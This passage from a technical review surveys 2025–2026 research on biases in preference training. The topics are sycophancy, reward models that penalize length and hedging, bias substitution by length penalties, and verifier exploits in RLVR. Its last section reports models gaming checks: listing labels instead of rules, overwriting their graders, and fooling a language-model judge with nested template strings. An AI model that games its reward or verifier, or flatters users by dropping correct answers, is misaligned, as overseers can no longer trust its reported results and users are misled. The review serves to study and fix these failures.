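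A model can also answer an impossible problem because it fails to see the flaw. The second number makes this explanation less likely because it covers only problems within the model's ability. The researchers also applied SimPO, a variant of DPO, and the rate rose. Steering, which adds a suitable vector to a model's internal activations, lowered the rate.

### Prompts that backfire and prompts that work

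Since a user can't retrain a model, the easiest remedy is to ask it not to flatter. Bhalla and Gligorić tested this on the debate questions by adding an instruction that begins "Do not be sycophantic" and tells the model to disregard the user's premise. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic. Claude Haiku, which already leaned slightly against the user, did so more. Claude Sonnet became less sycophantic, but not fully neutral. The instruction helped least when the user sounded most certain, which is when the models flattered most.

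A longer prompt with ten worked examples brought most scores close to zero. In each example, the model writes down what the user's remark suggests, what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, what general knowledge supports, and what it would answer with no remark at all, before giving a final answer. Claude Opus's score, for instance, fell from 1.40 to 0.02 with the most certain remarks, and Llama's ended at 0.06.

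A model that always said yes would also score zero, but the four models with reported shares said yes between 53.5% and 65.2% of the time, so they were still choosing between answers. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet still changed its answers when the prompt contained real evidence. The examples, which came from debate questions, also reduced flattery on the other two tasks for most models.

The longer prompt also failed in some cases. With the most certain remarks, Claude Haiku overcorrected further, to −0.37, and Gemma still scored 0.37. When choosing the better answer, Gemma became more sycophantic with moderately certain remarks. Some of the longer prompt's gain over the short instruction may come from extra reasoning rather than from considering the opposite remark, because the longer prompt let the model reason first while the short one allowed only a single word of output. The practical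 advice for users is to phrase the request as a neutral question, or to ask it both ways and see whether the answer changes.

### Where the habit starts

Fixing the preference data helps only if those data are at fault. The usual view is that preference training increases sycophancy, as the title of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this view in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Every model went through pretraining on general text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training with DPO or a similar method, in that order. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had a final stage of RLVR.

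The researchers used three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when a user argues against it. The second is the opinion test that Perez and colleagues built. ELEPHANT measures whether a model giving personal advice validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing of a problem. The table gives the percentage of flattering responses at each stage.

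| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
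| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised flattery in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. Every model's score after fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role.

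The 92% overstates fine-tuning's share on the opinion test, because a model that ignored the user would still score about 50%. Counting only points above 50, fine-tuning accounts for 83% of Tülu 3's score after preference training and 68% of OLMo 3's final score. The largest late increase came during RLVR, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points. The researchers could not look for a cause in that stage's data, because developers release only its prompts and rewards.

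Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for the source of the flattery. They recorded a model's internal activations on pairs of flattering and non-flattering answers and averaged the differences to get a direction associated with flattery. Adding this direction to the activations made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more flattering but had little effect on OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated this direction. Fine-tuning data and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning.

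Two of their own findings weaken the conclusion that human preferences weren't to blame for the flattery. In the preference data, the preferred answers scored higher on this direction than the rejected ones for all three models, so the training did favor flattery. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger commercial models that had gone through preference training themselves, so flattery that began in one company's preference data could have reached the open models as example answers to imitate.

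Two studies disagree about which training stage most increased OLMo 3's agreement with users. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of agreement more than doubled during preference training and then held steady through RLVR. Yang and colleagues found gains of 2 to 4 points during preference training and their largest jump during RLVR. The two groups measured agreement differently, which probably explains much of the gap. Both found that preference training increased agreement, with OLMo 3's scores rising on all three of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks at that stage.

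### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

Yao and colleagues argue that researchers disagree partly because they measure two behaviors under one name. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" appears before the question. In the other, the user objects after the model answers.

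They also distinguished how much a user's claim influences a model from how confident the model was in its original answer. Suppose one model gives answer A a probability of 80% and B 10%, so A leads by log 8, or about 2.1. Another gives A 50% and B 25%, a lead of log 2, or about 0.7. If a user's claim shifts both models toward B by 1.0, the first keeps its answer and the second switches. Counting switched answers would make the first model look less sycophantic, even though the claim influenced both equally.

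This distinction affects the first condition. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave a professor more weight than a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this order. In 196 of the 200 sentence pairs that Yao and colleagues compared, the same sentence was more influential before and after training. Later training also made the models firmer, multiplying their leads by roughly 2 to 20. Released models therefore switched answers less often, though they gave the user's claim no less weight. Part of the deference is not social, since merely mentioning that B is an option had between half and all of the effect of a professor endorsing it.

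When the user instead objected to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, while all the later versions abandoned them more often. Released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. When the user objected by naming another option, the later versions switched on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. With this kind of objection, OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers.

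Tülu 3 models gave way most often after fine-tuning, and preference training reduced this. OLMo 2 models gave way more often after every stage of training. SycEval shows the same contrast between Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, so the effect of preference training seems to depend on each developer's data and methods.

The results for pretrained models are harder to reconcile. On SycEval, these models yielded to the user more than any later version did, while Yao and colleagues found that they mostly kept their answers. SycEval's simulated users bring arguments and citations, and a language model grades the free-form replies, whereas Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read the probabilities of the answer letters. Their method covers only two turns and only models that answer without reasoning first. They mention another 2026 study in which small pretrained models abandoned their answers under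 a bare challenge about half the time.

### What preference data can and cannot fix

If Yang and colleagues are right about timing, cleaning the preference data would leave most flattery in place, because the model learns it before preference training. Engineers would also need to screen the fine-tuning examples. They could still use preference training to reduce flattery, since it lowered the scores in four of nine cases. The synthetic examples of 2023 fit this account, because they worked as an extra round of fine-tuning on models that had had no preference training.

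Yao and colleagues' results suggest that two kinds of deference need different fixes. Giving way under a bare objection appears after pretraining and varies between training recipes, so a developer could plausibly train it out with comparisons that favor standing by a correct answer. The released version of Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers when a user named an alternative, fewer than its pretrained version did, which is some evidence that such training can work. Deference to claims in the prompt appears earlier and is partly useful. A model should give a specialist's statement more weight than a guess, so preference data should adjust how much a claim counts without teaching the model to ignore it.

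Screening preference pairs for flattering text may also fail, because Blank and colleagues found that flattery can pass to a model through pairs whose content is neutral. The logarithm of a ratio predicted the trained model's flattery. The ratio is how often the model that wrote the preferred answers flatters users, divided by how often the model that wrote the rejected ones does. Rates of 30% and 10% would give a log-ratio of 1.1, and equal rates would give 0. An engineer could calculate this before training and use it to choose which models write the answers.

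Human comparisons need a more selective correction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three public sets of human comparisons with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. A flat penalty on agreement would also lower the scores of answers that agree appropriately, just as a flat penalty per token lowers the score of an explanation that needs to be long.

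The usual measure of flattery counts changed answers, so a fix that only makes a model more stubborn would pass most tests. Yao and colleagues point out that a firmer model also keeps its wrong answers when a user tries to correct them. They propose testing three properties separately: a model should keep a firmly held answer when a user objects without giving a reason, give a credible source more weight than a discredited one, and yield more readily when it was initially unsure. Each property appeared in some of the 13 models, but no model had all three.

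## 2025–2026: re-tests that found biases reversed, moved or still present

Most of the evidence for these fixes comes from the people who proposed them, and they usually measured only the bias they were trying to remove. In 2026, two teams with some members in common, based mainly at Stanford, ran broader checks. One looked for biases in current reward models, whose developers had already screened the training data for a preference for longer responses. The other trained a language model with a length penalty and measured what else changed.

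### Length bias with the opposite sign

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which shares a training recipe across different base models, and a fourth comes from AllenAI. These four score at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how often a reward model ranks the better answer first. The fifth dates from 2023, uses the older DeBERTa architecture, and has no correction for length.

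The researchers used grade-school math problems because lengthening a solution need not change whether it is correct. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong one (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be longer, averaging 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the longer version.

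The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model did so. The last two columns show the results after the researchers applied a correction to the reward model's activations.

| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Concise, corrected | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
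| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa performed at chance when the two solutions were about equally long, and its 83.7% accuracy came entirely from favoring longer solutions. The four newer models favored shorter ones. AllenAI's model was 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was wordy, so on many problems it scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

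Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the curated training data. This is an inference, because they did not train the same reward model with and without curation, but the pattern appears in models from two developers. Fein and colleagues also cite an earlier observation by Bu and colleagues (2025) that techniques for removing length bias often overcorrect and hurt later performance.

It is reasonable for a reward model to mark down a 477-word solution to a school problem, but a mistake to mark it down so much that length outweighs correctness. This mistake seems to matter mainly when one answer is far longer than the other. When the researchers had a small language model write 64 ordinary answers to each math question, the newer reward models' scores barely correlated with length (−0.02 to 0.03). On general instructions, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.13.

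### A penalty for admitting doubt

The same five models also penalized hedging. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is 42" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 42", using questions from four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. A reward model can reasonably prefer the direct version of a correct answer, but it should still score a hedged correct answer above a wrong one.

Adding the hedge to the correct answer cut accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On multiple-choice school math, Skywork Llama 8B scored the hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It also scored a confident wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge on more than 99% of these questions. A language model trained on such scores would learn to sound confident whether or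 not it was right.

Every reward model's accuracy also depended on whether the researchers put the correct answer in position A, B, C or D. DeBERTa tended to favor the last option, and the newer models tended to favor the first.

### Finding a direction and removing it

To correct these biases, the researchers edited the reward model's internal activations. Just before a reward model outputs its score, it holds the answer as a long list of numbers, h. Much as Yang and colleagues did for flattery, the researchers took the difference between the average h of verbose correct solutions and that of concise ones, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction p. They then removed that direction from every answer's activations:

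h′ = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1, the method removes everything along p, and the model computes its score from what remains. The method needs only a few hundred labeled examples per bias and no retraining.

Suppose h has two numbers, one tracking correctness and one tracking length, and the score is the first minus half the second. A concise correct answer at (2, 1) scores 1.5, a verbose correct one at (2, 4) scores 0, and a wrong one at (1, 1) scores 0.5, so the wrong answer beats the verbose correct one. The two correct answers differ only in the second number. Setting that number to zero for all three answers changes the scores to 2, 2 and 1, so both correct answers beat the wrong one.

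On the math problems, this closed most of the gap for three of the four newer models and left accuracy on concise solutions almost unchanged. The improvement for Skywork Llama 8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa lost its bias but returned to chance accuracy, because length had been its only useful signal.

The hedging correction worked even better. The average penalty for hedging fell from 22.6 points to almost zero, with individual models ending between −3.6 and 1.8. The corrected models still tended to prefer a direct answer on questions they ranked correctly and the hedge on questions they got wrong. The position correction was less complete. It cut the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across positions on school math from 27.7 points to 4.3, but the smallest Skywork model's spread only fell from 17.2 to 16.0.

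The removal strength α needs care because full removal can discard useful information. In a separate test, the researchers attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured how well the reward model's preferred label correlated with its own accuracy. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B. Half-strength removal preserved the information in the Llama model's preference for confident labels.

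### Why flattery and model style resist

To measure flattery, the researchers added a line such as "I think the answer is B" to questions that the reward model had answered correctly without it. When the suggested answer was wrong, the reward models chose it 24% to 63% of the time. DeBERTa did worst, at 63%, but AllenAI's much newer model still reached 58%.

The researchers then removed the direction that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing. On BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, this cut the rate at which Skywork Qwen 8B sided with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut the rate at which the model accepted correct suggestions, on questions it would otherwise have missed, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On school math, AllenAI's model sided with wrong suggestions more often after the change, rising from 75.6% to 88.7%, and accepted correct ones far less often, falling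 from 96.3% to 27.6%.

In the two-number example, the second number would now track agreement. It is high when an answer agrees with the user, whether the user is mistaken or well informed, so setting it to zero discards useful agreement along with flattery.

To see whether a better direction could separate harmful from helpful agreement, Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other (0.5 is guessing). For verbose versus concise solutions, AUC was 0.84–1.00, and removing one direction lowered it to 0.51–0.77. For harmful versus helpful agreement, it was only 0.49–0.77 before any removal. The two kinds of agreement are barely separable in the activations, so a linear correction can do little.

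Model style is a subtler bias. For 4,800 answers written by 24 language models, the researchers calculated how probable each answer was under each of ten language models, compared with the other nine. They then correlated these figures with the scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. A language model that wrote in that style would receive extra reward for it.

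The case that style resists correction is weaker than the case that flattery does. The researchers argue that style depends on the prompt and mixes with content, but they don't report testing the correction on it. In their classifier test, removing one direction lowered the AUC for style to between 0.53 and 0.62, about the same as for length. Some of the correlation may also reflect quality, if Qwen-like answers are better than the others in that dataset.

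### A length penalty that produced overconfidence

To see what a length fix does to a trained language model, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on the scores of Skywork Llama 8B. They subtracted a fixed price per token, as in *ODIN*:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens)/100

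The experiments used length-penalty weights of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value. At λ = 8, an answer that is 50 tokens longer than another needs a reward-model score 4 points higher to receive the same total reward.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
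| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form trivia) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | about the same | about the same |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the trained model also became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence predicted correctness less well. Without the penalty (λ = 0), confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty, not ordinary RLHF, caused the change. Checking only length and MMLU would not have revealed the problem.

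According to the researchers, a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words, and reward models already score hedged answers low. The reward model in this experiment is the one that lost 27 points of accuracy to hedging in the earlier test. Since both pressures favor confidence, a more confident style is an easy way to shorten an answer.

Confidence rose by only 0.04, though, while trivia accuracy fell by 15 points, and the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. Shorter answers may leave less room to work toward a fact, in which case the accuracy loss would be an overcorrection that coincided with a change of tone. The researchers' definition of substitution doesn't require a causal link, only that another unwanted trait shifts and true quality fails to improve.

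### Why a fixed test set can't settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues classify a fix by how it changes the quality of the trained model's answers and whether it shifts another unwanted trait. These criteria match the second and fourth of the tests applied to the length fixes. If quality rises and no other unwanted trait shifts, they call the fix a success. If quality rises but another trait shifts, they call it contaminated success. If another trait shifts and quality doesn't rise, they call it substitution, and if quality falls but no other trait shifts, they call it overcorrection.

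Their main theorem concerns reward model benchmarks, which score a fixed set of stored answers. They prove that the same reward model, fix and benchmark results are compatible with any of these four outcomes. Adding the true quality of every stored answer to the benchmark, or more kinds of test questions, doesn't change this.

An adaptation of their proof shows why. Suppose true quality is accuracy alone, while the reward is the equally weighted sum of length, confidence and accuracy, and the fix removes length from that sum. The three traits are unrelated in the benchmark's stored answers, so the fix appears to have no side effects there. Four engineers then use the corrected reward to train four different starting models at β = 1. The table gives the fix's effect on each trait, in standard deviations.

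| In the starting model's own writing, longer answers are | Confidence | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| less accurate | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| less accurate and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| slightly more accurate and less confident | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| more accurate | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

When the reward favored length, training made answers longer and also increased the traits that accompany length in that model's writing. Removing the reward for length reduces those traits too. If the model's longer answers hedge more, for example, removing the reward makes its answers more confident. Each change in the table is the correlation between length and the other trait in the starting model's answers, with the sign reversed. The benchmark can't be used to measure that correlation because it contains answers the starting model didn't write.

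"Substitution" here covers any shift in the other unwanted trait, up or down. In the original proof, length and that trait are positively correlated, so the trait becomes rarer in the substitution case.

Benchmark accuracy also doesn't reflect the size of scores. If a fix halves every score, the reward model still ranks every pair of answers the same way, so its accuracy doesn't change. But halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty, so the trained model will stay closer to where it started.

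The choice of test set can also change the fix itself. In a simulation, Lamparth and colleagues gave a reward model a curved preference for length and estimated its slope from test answers, as a simple correction would. With test answers of average length, the slope was positive and the fix subtracted a length bonus. With much shorter test answers, the slope was negative, so the same procedure added one. Changing the test answers alone turned a loss in true quality into a gain.

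### The remedy and its price

The researchers also prove that it is enough to optimize a language model against the reward twice, with and without the fix, and compare the two models' own answers for true quality and every other unwanted trait. The proof is short because they define the outcomes by exactly those quantities, but the result is useful as a checklist. They recommend using best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run on at least two starting models of different lineages, and reporting length, confidence and flattery each time.

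A suggested check for a fix that lowers quality is to repeat the run with the correction at partial strength. If some weaker version improves on the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong; otherwise, it was removing something that people rightly value.

The checklist takes more work than a benchmark score, and it still needs a measure of true quality. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a clean result rules out substitution only among the traits an engineer measured.

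The theorem proves that benchmarks can mislead, but not how often they do. In a 2025 study the researchers cite, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized a language model against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the result of optimizing against it was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. A benchmark score is therefore a decent rough guide to which reward model is better, but a poor way to confirm that a particular bias is gone.

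### A calibration that failed where it counted

In 2025 Zeyu Huang and colleagues proposed correcting length bias by fitting a smooth curve to a reward model's scores as a function of length and subtracting it. Both Stanford-led papers report a re-test of this fix on the five reward models. On AlpacaEval instructions, the average absolute correlation between reward and length, measured over all answers together, fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

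Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt, however, and a correlation over all prompts can hide a bias within individual prompts. Suppose one question has answers of 100 and 200 tokens that score 1 and 0, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens that score 1.5 and 0.5. The correlation between length and score over all four answers is zero, but on both questions the shorter answer scores one point higher.

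After calibration, all four newer reward models favored shorter answers among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the original one. On school math, all five models favored longer answers after calibration instead.

The next table gives the percentage of held-out math questions on which the highest-scoring of 64 answers was correct. "Direction removed" is the correction from Fein and colleagues.

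| Reward model | Uncorrected | Direction removed | Length calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.8 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 71.5 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 71.9 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 65.8 | 65.7 | 66.2 |

The calibration lowered the score of AllenAI's model by 3.6 points and did little for the rest. Removing the direction did no harm, but it helped only DeBERTa, the one model that had never had a length correction. DeBERTa's improvement accounts for the entire rise in the average, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

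### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution and overcorrection. In five of the works, true quality fell in at least one setting. These include *A Long Way to Go*, Park and colleagues' length term for DPO, and two works where the drop appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests. One of those two is the direction-removal method, which several of the same researchers had invented.

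Twelve more works found that the trained model's answers improved in quality, but did not track a stated list of other traits. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a trained model's quality. No work in the survey measured the trained model's confidence, the trait that training pressure shifted to in the GRPO experiment.

The survey found that evidence is missing, which doesn't show that the fixes fail. The standard is also new, and most researchers could not have known to meet it. The twelve reported gains are still some evidence. More importantly, the missing evidence concerns the traits most likely to change when engineers try to control length.

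### Traits that travel with length

Substitution requires unwanted traits that occur together in the model's own answers, and length is correlated with several such traits. Flattering answers, however, tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts about quarrels in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt.

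A likely reason is that telling people they were wrong takes more explanation than telling them they were right. At roughly four characters per token, the difference is about 31 tokens, or about 2.5 points of reward under the λ = 8 penalty, so penalizing length could end up rewarding flattery.

No one has shown this risk coming true so far. In the GRPO runs, the rate at which the model gave way to users did not change significantly as the penalty rose. When the researchers asked the same models for a bare verdict instead of an open-ended reply, the link between that rate and length was too weak to be reliable.

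Reward gaming can also move to formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text as separate biases, and measures each by counting. It cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that reward models can prefer an opening such as "Sure!". Paragraph breaks and bold text tend to accumulate as an answer grows, so a length penalty would probably reduce them too. It would not reduce a preference for exclamation marks, which add almost no length. Lists became more common even with Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, and a length penalty may not discourage them either, because they can be shorter than the paragraphs they replace.

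### How much the re-tests can bear

The only full demonstration of substitution used one 3-billion-parameter language model, one reward model and one form of penalty, tested at three strengths. It used accuracy on trivia questions to measure true quality, though users want more than facts from a chat assistant. A penalty that adapts to the prompt, or a method that separates length from quality inside the reward model, might not have the same side effect. The reward models are all public and have at most 8 billion parameters, and companies do not publish comparable tests of the ones they use. Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer co-wrote both papers, so neither independently confirms the other.

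The same papers contain evidence that careful fixes help. Removing the length direction raised the length-controlled win rate under best-of-64 for four of the five reward models, although the three Skywork models gained less than 2 points each and AllenAI's model lost nearly 4. It also cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. General accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, well within the 5-point margin the researchers had set. That margin is generous, since it equals the whole spread among the benchmark's top five models.

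Data curation has also worked well, although the curated models now penalize long answers. The four curated reward models score between 70% and 89% on RewardBench 2, against 26% for the 2023 model, and they side with a mistaken user less often. An engineer who switched from the 2023 model to a Skywork one would have to watch for answers that are too short and too confident, but would be training with a far more accurate reward model.

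## 2025–2026: exploits of verifiers and the fixes tried in training

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found only seven that tested a defense against exploitable false passes during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Most of these experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. In many of them, the researchers planted the loophole so that they could tell when the model used it.

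### Exploits and the patches that followed

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model must work out a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", from labeled examples. The verifier checked only whether the model's output gave each example the right label. Models trained with RLVR stopped looking for rules and listed the labels instead (train 1 goes east, train 2 goes west), which passes the check without solving the puzzle.

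The researchers' stricter check applies the same output to a logically equivalent puzzle, such as one with the trains renamed. A real rule still gives the right labels, but a list of the old names fails. In controlled training experiments, models learned the shortcut under the original check, and the stricter check eliminated it. According to Gupta and Joshi, training reward and true reward began to separate after about 250 steps under the original check, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 out of 10. Under the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero.

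Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 experiment in which Khalifa and colleagues deliberately let models overwrite the program that graded them. Only two of eight models learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone, and their true reward stalled. The researchers then fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained the exploit. Two, both from the Qwen family, began exploiting the grader within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The other four exploited it little or not at all.

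In a similar experiment by Wu and Tang (2026), the model tried to rewrite the evaluator, failed, and stopped trying, but later attempts succeeded. By the end, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, cheated in 99.9% of its answers and solved 1.2% of the problems.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that nobody planted. Gaia2 is Meta's benchmark for AI agents that do tasks on a simulated phone. Its verifier compares every action that changes something on the phone with a human-written solution. Details such as an email's ID must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text is equivalent. The search tasks have only one action that the verifier checks, the final message to the user. During reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complex strings of code. One example begins as an answer about the user's most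 frequent contact, continues with nested template commands and never names anyone.

These strings overwhelmed the judge, which passed them. The researchers added a general check on the message's style and report that it prevented further exploits in follow-up runs, but they give no exploit rates from before or after the change. The verifier also agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 hand-labeled runs. Those runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, so the figure doesn't show how well the verifier resists exploits by a model trained on its verdicts.

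Language-model judges can also fail on much simpler outputs. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. The researchers fine-tuned the judge to reject the strings that had fooled it, which cut the average number of false passes per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. But when they searched again, they found new strings that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. The fix worked throughout training, though a model that trained longer or explored more might have found the new strings.

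### Why some errors spread and others fade

The harm from a verifier's errors depends less on their frequency than on whether the model can cause them deliberately. Suppose a verifier makes random mistakes, passing 10% of wrong answers and failing 10% of correct ones. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favors correct answers, but the difference is 0.8 instead of 1. In general the difference is

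J = 1 − (false pass rate) − (false failure rate)

Random errors mostly just slow learning as long as J is well above zero. In one study in the survey, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72% on a math test after training with 40% of the verifier's verdicts reversed, compared with 76% when every verdict was correct. With half the verdicts reversed, J is zero, and the model learned nothing. Some models tolerate less noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed.

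An error that the model can trigger is far more damaging. In simple arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026), a verifier that wrongly rewarded the keyword "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A similar loophole that rewarded answers opening with "Certainly" left accuracy at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a loophole that worked only half the time, because the trick earned too little reward compared with solving the problem. The harm was roughly proportional to the reward from the trick multiplied by how often the model produced it before training.

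Moya and colleagues derived a condition for exploits to make up a growing share of the answers that a verifier accepts. If q is their current share, it grows whenever

L + q × D² > 0

D measures how much exploits and correct answers differ in terms of the model's parameters. L is positive if the parameter changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor exploits over correct answers, and negative if they favor correct answers over exploits. If L = −0.5 and D² = 1.25, exploits' share of accepted answers shrinks when it is below 40% and grows when it is above. The threshold isn't fixed in a real run, because L and D change as the model does. But the formula may explain why Wu and Tang's models learned to cheat most readily when honest reward was scarce. When few answers are correct, a few successful exploits make up a large share of the accepted ones.

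### False passes against false failures

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* could compare the two kinds of error because the exact score of every answer was known. The model had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that decided the outcome. Each request had ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and there were only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program could work out exactly which features were decisive. The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of named features that were decisive) and recall (the share of decisive features that the model named).

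If three features decide a case, an explanation that names only those three scores 1. One that also names five others has perfect recall but a precision of 3/8, so it scores about 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the named features are enough to decide the case gives both explanations full marks.

The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on this task until its exact score was 0.731, then trained it for 150 steps against either the exact reward or a deliberately degraded one. The table shows one run of each.

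| Reward used in training | Reward at the end of training | Exact score on new cases | Features named, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.838 | 5.3 to 3.9 |
| Checks only sufficiency | 1.00 | 0.667 | 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Checks only recall | 1.00 | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.00 | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Random errors, 5% per feature | 0.81 | 0.821 | 4.7 to 3.8 |
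| Random errors, 15% per feature | 0.52 | 0.678 | 5.8 to 4.3 |
| One rule missing | 0.62 | 0.875 | 5.0 to 3.3 |
| Language-model judge | 1.00 | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

The two rewards that ignore needless features taught the model to pad its explanations, and its exact score fell below the starting point. The reward for the decision alone gave nearly every answer full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The verifier with a missing rule gave scores that were much too low, but it still ranked explanations almost correctly and did no harm. The judge, a version of Claude Haiku, also did no harm.

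The researchers found that the loss in exact score followed a simple formula:

loss ≈ b × s × u

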